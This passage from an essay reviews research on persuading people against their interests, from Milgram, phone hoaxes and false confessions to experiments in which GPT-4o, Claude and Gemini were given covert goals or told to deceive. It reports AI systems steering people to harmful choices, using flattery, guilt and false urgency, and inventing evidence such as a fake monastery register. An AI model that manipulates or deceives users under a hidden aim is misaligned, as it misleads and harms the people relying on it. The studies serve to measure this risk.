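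Modern ethics committees would not allow Milgram's original procedure, so Jerry Burger repeated part of it for *Replicating Milgram* (2009). Milgram's disobedient volunteers had most often stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out. Of those who went past it, 79 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Burger therefore ended each session at 150 volts. He also excluded anyone who seemed likely to find it too distressing, and told participants three times that they could leave and keep their $50. In his main condition, 28 of 40 people (70 per cent) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. Seeing another participant refuse made little difference. Burger's results suggest that people had not become much less obedient in 45 years, although he could only infer how many would have reached 450 volts.

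Milgram thought his volunteers came to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter and stopped feeling responsible. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific work he seemed to be doing, a view they call engaged followership. It explains why volunteers stopped when the experimenters disagreed with each other, and why fewer obeyed when the victim was close enough to compete for their sympathy. It also fits how people responded to the prompts to continue. In Burger's study, nobody continued after hearing the last prompt, the only direct order. The prompt that appeals to the needs of the experiment was more effective, which would be odd if people were just following orders.

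It is also unclear how many of Milgram's volunteers believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) analysed questionnaires the volunteers filled in after the experiments and found that those who thought the shocks were real were more likely to stop early. If many of those who obeyed suspected a trick, the results overstate how much pain people will inflict when ordered to.

Which premise failed depends on which explanation of the volunteers' obedience is right. If they believed they ought to stop but could not bring themselves to defy the experimenter, the premise about choice failed, and the small steps from one switch to the next made defiance harder. If they trusted his assurance that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, the premise about belief failed. On Haslam and Reicher's reading, the volunteers chose in line with a goal they had adopted, partly because of false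 information about the study.

Milgram asked people to hurt somebody else. Martin Orne and Frederick Evans (1965) came closer to testing self-harm. With hidden safeguards in place, they told participants to pick up a venomous snake and to take a coin out of a dish of acid with their bare hands. Five of six hypnotised people tried to do both, and so did all six people who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Afterwards, participants said they had been sure that the experimenters would not let them come to harm. The result gives the sceptic some support, because they did not believe they were hurting themselves. But a person who assumes that a legitimate authority would never ask for anything dangerous can be harmed by someone posing as one.

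### A policeman's voice

Milgram's volunteers had met the experimenter in person, but far fewer obeyed when he gave orders by telephone. Telephone orders can still work in some settings. In a 1966 study, Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" call 22 hospital nurses and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, which was actually harmless. Twenty-one were on their way to the patient when an observer stopped them. In a similar 1977 study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, nurses knew the drug well and could consult colleagues nearby, and 16 of 18 refused to give the overdose.

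For about a decade, until 2004, a man who claimed to be a police officer telephoned restaurants and shops across the United States. He told managers that an employee had stolen something and that they must detain and strip-search the suspect for him. Andrew Wolfson, a reporter for the Louisville *Courier-Journal*, described the calls in *A Hoax Most Cruel* (2005). There were about 70 known cases in some 30 states.

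In the best-documented case, at a McDonald's in Kentucky in 2004, the caller kept staff on the line for more than three hours. An assistant manager took an 18-year-old employee's clothes and later left her own fiancé to guard the young woman. He sexually assaulted her on the caller's instructions. The hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part and the assistant manager called her boss. The assistant manager lost her job and received a year's probation, and her fiancé went to prison. A jury acquitted the man accused of making the call.

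Here the premise about belief failed from the start, because the managers wrongly thought the caller was a policeman. Cooperating therefore seemed lawful and safe, at least while the requests were modest. The employee thought she might lose her job or go to jail, but that threat was part of the same deception. The assistant manager plainly acted against her interests, although it's harder to explain by that belief alone why she followed the later instructions, which no real policeman could have had a reason to give. By then she had spent hours doing what the caller asked, and refusing would have meant admitting that she had been wrong from the beginning.

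Nobody knows how many managers hung up. A hoaxer can call one restaurant after another until somebody believes him, and the police are likely to hear only about the calls that work. The 70 cases therefore show that a caller can do this to some ordinary employees, but not how likely it is to work on any given one.

### False confessions

Reasoning people can be persuaded to confess to things they did not do. A false confession to a serious crime may lead to decades in prison, but Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested a harmless version in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). They asked 75 students to type letters on a computer and warned them not to touch one key, which would crash it. The computer then crashed by design, and the experimenter accused the student. None of them had pressed the key, but 69 per cent signed a confession. Among students who had typed fast and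 been accused by a false witness, everyone signed, and 65 per cent told somebody outside the room that they had done it. Among slow typists with no false witness, 35 per cent signed.

Pressing a key is easy to do by accident, and admitting it had few consequences. Melissa Russano and colleagues (2005) therefore accused students of something they would remember, helping another person to cheat on a test. Only 6 per cent of innocent students confessed when the interrogator used neither of two tactics. This rose to 18 per cent when he played down the seriousness of the cheating, 14 per cent when he offered a deal, and 43 per cent when he did both. Guilty students confessed much more often in every condition, but their confession rate was a smaller multiple of the innocent students' rate when he used both tactics.

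Real suspects also make false confessions when the stakes are high. By 2020 the Innocence Project, a legal charity, had counted 375 people in the United States whom DNA evidence had cleared after conviction, and about 29 per cent of these cases involved a false confession. The share is lower, roughly one in eight, in the National Registry of Exonerations, which also covers people cleared by other kinds of evidence. These figures don't measure how likely an innocent suspect is to confess, because nobody records how many innocent people the police question.

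The two experiments suggest that different premises fail. A false witness made the fast typists doubt their own memories, so the failure was in what they believed. The same thing can happen in real interrogations, because American police are allowed to lie to suspects about the evidence. A student who accepts a deal is responding to an inducement, which the argument leaves aside. Many real suspects also want the questioning to stop and think they can prove their innocence later. They give too much weight to immediate relief, so the premise about choice fails.

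Police interrogations rely on more than words, however. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo (2004) collected 125 proven false confessions, and in the cases where they could establish the length of the questioning, it averaged 16.3 hours. The suspect was usually in custody, tired and cut off from anyone who might have given advice. Nearly a third of the false confessors were under 18. A free and rested adult who can call a lawyer is in a much stronger position.

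### Cults and coaxed suicide

For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church, a movement that critics accused of brainwashing. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within about two years. The attendees had already agreed to spend a weekend or longer listening to members, so the share who joined among everyone the movement approached must have been far lower. These findings are evidence against the common claim that a skilled cult leader can make anyone believe anything.

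On 18 November 1978 more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American religious movement, died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, after their leader, Jim Jones, called on them at a meeting to die together. This is the most extreme case of its kind, and it is a poor test of persuasion. About 300 of the dead were minors, and adults killed the younger children, who could not have consented. Armed guards surrounded the meeting. The members had given Jones their property and lived in remote jungle that they could not easily leave, and he had told them for months that enemies were coming to torture them. One woman argued against him in front of everyone, and the others shouted her down.

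No one can say how many of the adults would have refused if they had been free to leave. Some do seem to have died willingly, and for them two premises had failed. They believed false claims about the danger they faced, and years in the movement had changed what they cared about. Persuasion played a larger part in the earlier steps. Many members freely joined a church that promised racial equality, gave it their savings and followed it abroad. But by the last day they depended on Jones for almost everything, so he could offer them a choice that no speaker could have offered a stranger.

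A Massachusetts case comes closer to persuasion by words alone. Conrad Roy was 18 when he killed himself in 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, who was 17, communicated with him mostly by text and phone. She had repeatedly encouraged him to kill himself, and when he had second thoughts during the attempt, she told him to go on. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter. The state's highest court upheld the verdict in 2019, accepting that her words, spoken from miles away, had overcome his will to live.

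Roy had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before, so the premise about honest evidence failed in his case. That premise covers only ordinary people who find their lives worth living. He was already close to the act, and pressure that would have had no effect on most people may have been decisive. His case refutes the broad idea that words cannot contribute to someone's death, though not Caplan's claim, which was only about himself. At any time, many people are in a state like Roy's.

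### Rare, selected, slow, and more than words

A sceptic can raise four objections to this evidence, and their strength varies by case. One is that such cases are rare, which is true of grave harm but not of harm in general. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 18 older Americans with no cognitive impairment falls victim to fraud each year. If the risk were the same for everyone and independent from year to year, 44 per cent would be defrauded at least once in ten years. The true share is lower if some people fall victim repeatedly, but it is still not negligible. Most of these losses are small, however, with a median of $100 in a 2017 survey that the FTC mentions.

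Ruinous losses are much less common. The 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025 amount to fewer than 1 for every 3,000 American adults. If only 6.7 per cent of victims complained, there would have been about 1.1 million victims, or roughly 1 in 250 adults. That is still a small minority, but so many cases would count against the claim that no one can be talked into such a loss.

The objection about selection is stronger, because victims come disproportionately from people who respond, and fraudsters and hoaxers move on from those who don't. In the Chicago experiment, 12 of the 17 people who telephoned the fake agency cooperated, compared with about half of those who only picked up the phone. The number of victims is therefore little guide to whether a persuader could succeed with one person chosen in advance. But selection doesn't support the claim that no reasoning person can be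 persuaded into serious harm, since the people selected include psychologists, college graduates and retired people who were managing their own money.

Caplan's example was a ten-word message, whereas large investment and romance frauds take weeks or months, and cults take years. The extra time lets victims reconsider and lets relatives and banks step in, but it also lets the persuader build a false record of honesty, which a short message could not do. Impersonating an authority works faster. The Kentucky hoax took an afternoon and evening, and a fake bank official can empty an account in less time.

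The objection that something besides words made people comply applies best to Jonestown and to police interrogations, where people could not simply walk away. Milgram's volunteers could leave, but they were in an impressive laboratory with the experimenter standing behind them. The objection fails for online fraud, where the victim is at home, free to close the application or ask a friend, and the fraudster can reach him only through text, speech or pictures on a screen. Fraudsters often encourage victims to keep the matter secret, but they have to talk them into that too.

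A sceptic who accepts these answers no longer thinks it impossible to persuade reasoning people to do themselves serious harm, but still thinks it uncommon and possible only under certain conditions. Usually the victim must trust a source that doesn't deserve it and act before getting a second opinion. The maintenance worker in Kentucky refused on hearing what the caller wanted. The assistant manager, who had agreed to each request as it came, stopped when she spoke to her boss.

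## Experiments in which an AI steers people towards worse choices

Experiments include the people who refuse a persuader, most of whom are missing from records of fraud and hoaxes. Researchers choose at random who meets the persuader and then count everyone's answers. Three teams have run such experiments with an AI system as the persuader, and each gave the system an aim that participants did not know about. The researchers could not ethically do anyone real harm, so participants made imaginary decisions or stood to lose a bonus of at most £10.

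### A shopping assistant with a hidden motive

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to put themselves in someone else's place and make three decisions, each with four options. About half the participants shopped for a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and clothes. One option met the shopper's needs and budget. The others were a cheap, nonexistent product with hardly any reviews, an expensive one with features the shopper had not asked for, and one whose low price came with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. The rest decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The good option was to tackle the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent without reflecting, or take all the blame.

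Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. The covertly motivated one earned 100 points if the user came to favour one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and nothing for the good one. The strategy-equipped assistant had the same scoring, plus a list of eleven manipulative strategies such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

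| Assistant | Shopping: shift to a harmful option | Shopping: shift to the best option | Emotional: shift to a harmful option | Emotional: shift to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Covertly motivated | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Strategy-equipped | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

In their abstract, Sabour and colleagues give figures for harmful shifts in shopping that differ from those in the table: 35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent for the covertly motivated one. The table's figures are probably right, because its four possible outcomes for each assistant add up to 100 per cent. The gap between the two assistants is large in both sets of figures.

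A "harmful shift" also includes moving from one harmful option to another, so these percentages overstate how many people gave up a good choice. The ratings are easier to interpret. Among shoppers, the assistant with a hidden objective raised the average rating of the option it was pushing from 5.5 to 7.0 out of 10, while the rating of the best option fell from 6.4 to 5.8. In the emotional dilemmas, the best option fell only from 6.9 to 6.7, but the harmful option rose from about 5.8 to 7.2 and overtook it. People who talked to the neutral assistant rated the best option higher afterwards in both kinds of decision, so part of the harm to the other participants was that they missed out on good advice.

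Adding the list of strategies made almost no difference to how often people shifted. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. However, the assistant without the list still had the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities before each reply. GPT-4o can also flatter people without being given a definition of flattery. The result suggests that spelling out manipulative strategies adds little when a model already has a hidden objective.

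The experiment also lacked an assistant that openly recommended one of the options. The neutral assistant did not favor any option, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the hidden motive and how much from hearing one side argued for ten turns.

Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants who had a manipulative assistant called it helpful, compared with 87 to 98 per cent of those who had the neutral one. Among shoppers, 29 per cent of those with the strategy-equipped assistant mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, compared with 13 per cent of those with the covertly motivated one and none of those with the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about this directly, so more people may have been suspicious. Still, these answers fit the earlier point that listeners protect themselves by considering what a speaker stands to gain, because a shopping assistant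 has no obvious stake in which fitness tracker somebody buys.

Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to sway. They tested 27 characteristics in each kind of decision, including age, education, personality and trust in AI. Only two of the 54 possible links were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Neither involved education, which is in line with the mixed findings on fraud victims. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. It also excluded people who reported a physical or mental illness, some of whom might have been more vulnerable.

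### Quiz takers with a reason to be right

People spending an imaginary shopper's money have little reason to check the advice they get. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants could earn money for accurate answers. In February 2025, 888 people in the United States took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions tested general knowledge, and some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a civilisation that never existed. Others asked for forecasts, such as whether a share index would be higher in two weeks.

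Of these quiz takers, 180 answered alone, 354 discussed each question online with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10, twice the basic fee for taking part.

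When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.1 per cent for human persuaders. When it argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for humans. People who answered alone were wrong 29.8 per cent of the time, so the change in accuracy is a better measure of the persuaders' effect than these rates.

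| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude's false arguments cut accuracy by 15.1 points. Since 70.2 per cent of answers would otherwise have been right, its persuasion rate was 15.1 ÷ 70.2, or about 22 per cent. Its true arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points out of a possible 29.8, a persuasion rate of about 41 per cent. Human persuaders' rates were about 11 per cent for false arguments and 26 per cent for true ones.

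Both kinds of persuader were better at steering people towards right answers than wrong ones, but people could still be misled. Part of the difference probably came from what quiz takers already knew. Someone who is certain that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon will not give up that answer after a two-minute chat. But people who would have chosen a wrong answer were often guessing, so they had little reason to resist a correction.

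Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so the quiz takers it advised scored about (82.4 + 55.1) ÷ 2 = 68.8 per cent overall, roughly what they would have scored by ignoring it. But talking to Claude raised their average stated confidence in their answers to 78.9 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for people working alone. A Bayesian listener who knew how often Claude argued for the wrong answer would not have gained this false confidence.

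Some of Claude's false arguments included invented evidence. One question was whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude claimed that it was, and when the quiz taker asked for documents, it described a monastery register that listed him as "Brother Luther". The quiz taker was right to ask for evidence, but had only a few minutes and was not allowed to search the web. In ordinary life, many people could have checked the claim in seconds.

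Claude was told that its partner had consented to a game in which lying was allowed, so the experiment measures how well the model can mislead people when asked, not how often it would do so otherwise. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that such words may explain about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead in overall compliance.

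They also say that the persuaders affected quiz takers' earnings, but the sums were small. Only 50 of the 708 people with a partner won the £10, so for most of them one more wrong answer cost nothing. The incentives gave people a reason to try, but they were far too weak to show how people would behave with their savings at risk.

### Trust that wears off

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about one percentage point per question, from about 13 points on the first question of the quiz to about four on the tenth. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start. Claude became less persuasive mainly when it argued for wrong answers, where compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its arguments for right answers did not fall significantly.

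Quiz takers seem to have noticed that Claude was unreliable. Liu and colleagues looked at cases in which Claude argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right one. Afterwards, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent, while compliance with human persuaders barely changed after the same experience, going from 60.0 to 59.1 per cent. People who know more are both more likely to catch a false claim and less likely to take advice later, which could explain part of the drop, but this should have lowered compliance with human persuaders too.

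It is unclear why people forgave humans more easily. When asked at the end, 91 per cent of those who had talked to Claude said that it was an AI. But about half of those who had talked to a human also thought their partner was an AI, and they did not become more resistant to that partner's wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's style mattered more than whether people thought it was an AI, since its messages repeated the same patterns and sounded certain even when the quiz taker knew the messages were wrong.

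These results support the sceptic's view that people keep track of who has misled them. But the design made this fairly easy, because Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, often about things people knew. A persuader who could choose when to lie would do better to be accurate until a lie mattered, as investment fraudsters do when they let a victim withdraw a small profit.

Liu and colleagues then partly repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, replacing the forecasts with questions about conspiracy theories and personal finance, such as whether gold has grown in value more than American shares over the past century. Of the 559 participants, those who answered alone were right 75.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 83.6 per cent when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and fell to 57.8 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. That gives persuasion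 rates of about 34 per cent for right answers and 23 per cent for wrong ones, and the rate for wrong answers nearly matches Claude's. Compliance also declined over the quiz, by about 0.8 points per question.

The second experiment had no human persuaders, so DeepSeek is compared with those in the first, on the question types that both experiments used. DeepSeek was better at promoting wrong answers, with 34.7 per cent compliance against the humans' 28.2 per cent, but not significantly better at promoting right ones. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

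These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The version of Claude dates from October 2024, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models. The persuasion rates could therefore be too low for current models, or too high if newer models more often refuse to deceive people, even when told that it is a game.

### How much manipulative tactics add

Akbulut and colleagues tested a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on a much larger scale. Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who each did one of three tasks. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary £1,000, $1,000 or ₹100,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. In the policy task, they gave their opinion on a public issue such as farm subsidies.

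Participants stated a preference on a scale from 0 to 100, received one-sided information, and then stated their preference again. About a third talked to Gemini, which the researchers had given a covert goal and told to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version with the same covert goal but with instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anybody. The rest read flip cards instead of talking to an AI.

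The cards were biased too. In the finance task, for example, people the experimenters wanted to steer towards the risky fund read three points in its favour and three against the safe one. The results therefore show how much more people moved after talking to the AI than after reading one-sided cards, rather than how much more they moved than people who were left alone.

Akbulut and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios. Among people who began by preferring the fund that the cards argued against, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds of switching were 153 ÷ 282, or 0.54. With the AI that had been told to manipulate, 327 switched and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4. The share who switched rose from 35 to 65 per cent, which is slightly less than double, so the odds ratio does not mean that people were 3.4 times as likely to switch.

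The percentages in the table come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on switching include only people whose starting preference went against the message.

| Outcome | Biased flip cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested a small bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
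| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up some of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model used manipulative cues more often when it was instructed to manipulate. A language model checked every response in the policy conversations for eight such cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming outsiders. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses when the instructions asked for manipulation and in 8.8 per cent when they gave only a goal. The goal by itself also seems to make some difference. In simulated conversations, where rates were generally higher, cues appeared in 22.3 per cent of responses when the model had only a goal and in 1.9 per cent when its task was to help the user reach a decision.

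More manipulation did not usually produce more influence. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two AI conditions on four outcomes in each of three tasks. The explicitly manipulative version did significantly better in only three of the twelve comparisons. Two of these were in the health task, where the goal-only version did no better than the flip cards and sometimes worse.

The health results may have more to do with the cards used for comparison than with the subject. The cards in that task looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and they influenced participants more than the cards in the other tasks did. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health, possibly because its built-in safeguards limited what it would say.

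Some tactics may backfire. In the policy conversations, people whose AI had appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards its position, while those whose AI had blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model might, for instance, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

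The cue counts are also uncertain. The language model that made them classified about 95 per cent of clear examples correctly, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult ones. If it often missed subtle manipulation, the goal-only version may have been more manipulative than it appeared.

Even so, both this experiment and the one with GPT-4o suggest that a hidden aim often matters more than manipulative tactics. An AI with an aim can answer each objection as it comes up and leave out facts that favour the other side. Like the simulated propagandist who passed on only the studies that suited him, it doesn't need to say anything false. A check for guilt or false urgency would have found nothing wrong with about nine in ten of the goal-only version's responses.

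Like the experiment with GPT-4o, this one didn't include an AI that was open about its aim, so we don't know how much hiding the aim mattered. If Mercier is right about how people treat speakers with an obvious interest, the AI would have swayed participants less had they known its aim.

The effects also varied between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, they were more likely to commit money or take other action, but their existing opinions were less likely to become more extreme. Persuasion rates measured in American or British volunteers may therefore be poor predictors of rates in other countries.

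### Opinions moved more than money did

If people are more careful when they have more to lose, persuasion should become less effective as the requested action requires a greater sacrifice. The policy task gives some evidence of this. Compared with the flip cards, the AI told to manipulate persuaded about 26 per cent of the remaining opponents to switch sides. The corresponding rate was about 10 per cent for agreeing to sign a petition and 3 per cent for donating money, though the donation result was not statistically significant. In the health task, too, the AI had no clear effect on whether people gave up money for a trial.

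The pattern fits the sceptic's weaker claim, but a simpler explanation is that the AI had argued only about the policy, not the donation, and many people support a policy without giving money to campaign for it. A fraudster would focus the conversation on the payment.

In the finance task, participants could keep a bonus of about £1 or invest it in the strategy they had just chosen. About 62 per cent of those who talked to the AI told to manipulate them invested at least some of it, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. But the bonus could double as well as halve, so investing it was not clearly a mistake. Neither fund was a bad choice either, since the risky one offered larger gains as well as larger losses. By the informed standard, most of the people who changed their minds in this task had not acted against their interests.

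The other two experiments do have clearly worse choices, since nobody who understood the options would want a product that does not exist, or a wrong answer when accuracy could win them a prize. They show that an AI can get competent adults to make such mistakes within minutes, which counts against the premise that reasoning people reliably discount bad evidence. However, none of the three experiments tests whether an AI could talk someone into serious harm, because no participant stood to lose their savings, health or safety. The staged fraud in Chicago was closer to a real test in one respect, since the people it reached did not know it was staged.

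## How far AI out-persuades people, and why

In the quiz experiment from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude misled people more often than human persuaders did, but those persuaders were ordinary members of an online panel. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against much stronger persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

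### Against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The effects in the table are differences from a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

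Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

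| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 13 points. In a separate analysis of the first two experiments, their lead over the uncoached debaters was larger, at 6.0 points. Coaching involved 43 debaters, who returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

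The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans. These shares include people who would have changed their answer anyway, so they overstate how many people were persuaded.

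### More claims, faster

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems to about 92 seconds per reply and had them write about 55 words. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were then equally persuasive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of −1.7 to 1.6 points.

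An AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person showed no sign of being more persuasive than a good debater. This is consistent with Caplan's claim that no ten words could make him kill himself, because words don't have that kind of power.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words helped because they contained more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. People who talked to the restricted AI also gave ratings about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower for how well it understood them.

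The restriction is good evidence that length and speed cause the AI's lead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, which fell at the same time. The number of claims doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why quantity helps. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

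Quantity may also explain why Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found no AI advantage. They compared Claude with a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the same lower college fees as state residents. Claude moved support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. But the researchers had told the chatbot to use simple language, listen and build rapport, and it typically wrote about 260 to 280 words in a whole conversation, fewer than Hackenburg's AI wrote in a single reply.

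### Training, instructions and personal data

An earlier and larger project pointed to information as the main source of AI persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and measured how much various changes to the models increased their persuasiveness.

| Change | Added shift in opinion, in points |
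|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them came from later training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. The second model in the table learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o, so a persuader does not need access to the largest models.

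Personal information made little difference. The models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. No method of using this information added more than one point, compared with an effect of 8.5 points without it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The question isn't settled. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, cite evidence that tailoring works in a variety of settings and say most scholars accept its power. A profile may add little in a conversation because the model can already respond to what the person types. A romance fraudster also learns much more about a victim over several months than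 a few demographic facts.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Another AI model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average system.

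When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

### Reasons that nobody has time to check

These findings support much of what Mercier says about persuasion. In the *Levers* experiments, telling a model to supply evidence worked better than any other strategy, including storytelling. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, a doorstep method that relies on listening and sharing personal experiences. If people were gullible in the way Mercier denies, psychological tricks should have done better than facts.

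Listeners also seem to consider the speaker's motives, as Mercier would expect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

But people can respond to reasons and still be unable to tell whether the facts behind them are true. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated as true ones with both persuasion and the feeling of having learned a lot. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, participants received about one every 23 seconds, and had to fit any checking around reading the messages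 and writing replies.

The checks that Sperber and colleagues describe don't help much here. An invented figure for the cost of a housing policy can be as plausible as the real one, and most listeners have no figure to compare it with. Participants could judge whether the claims, if true, supported the conclusion, but they had to trust that the claims were true. Even an AI that made only true claims could have left out the other side's best evidence.

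A defender of Mercier can fairly answer that participants had no reason to check, because a worse opinion about a housing policy had no consequences for them. This implies that someone about to transfer their savings would stop and check. The experiments didn't test whether people would, but many victims of investment fraud had weeks to check and still lost their money.

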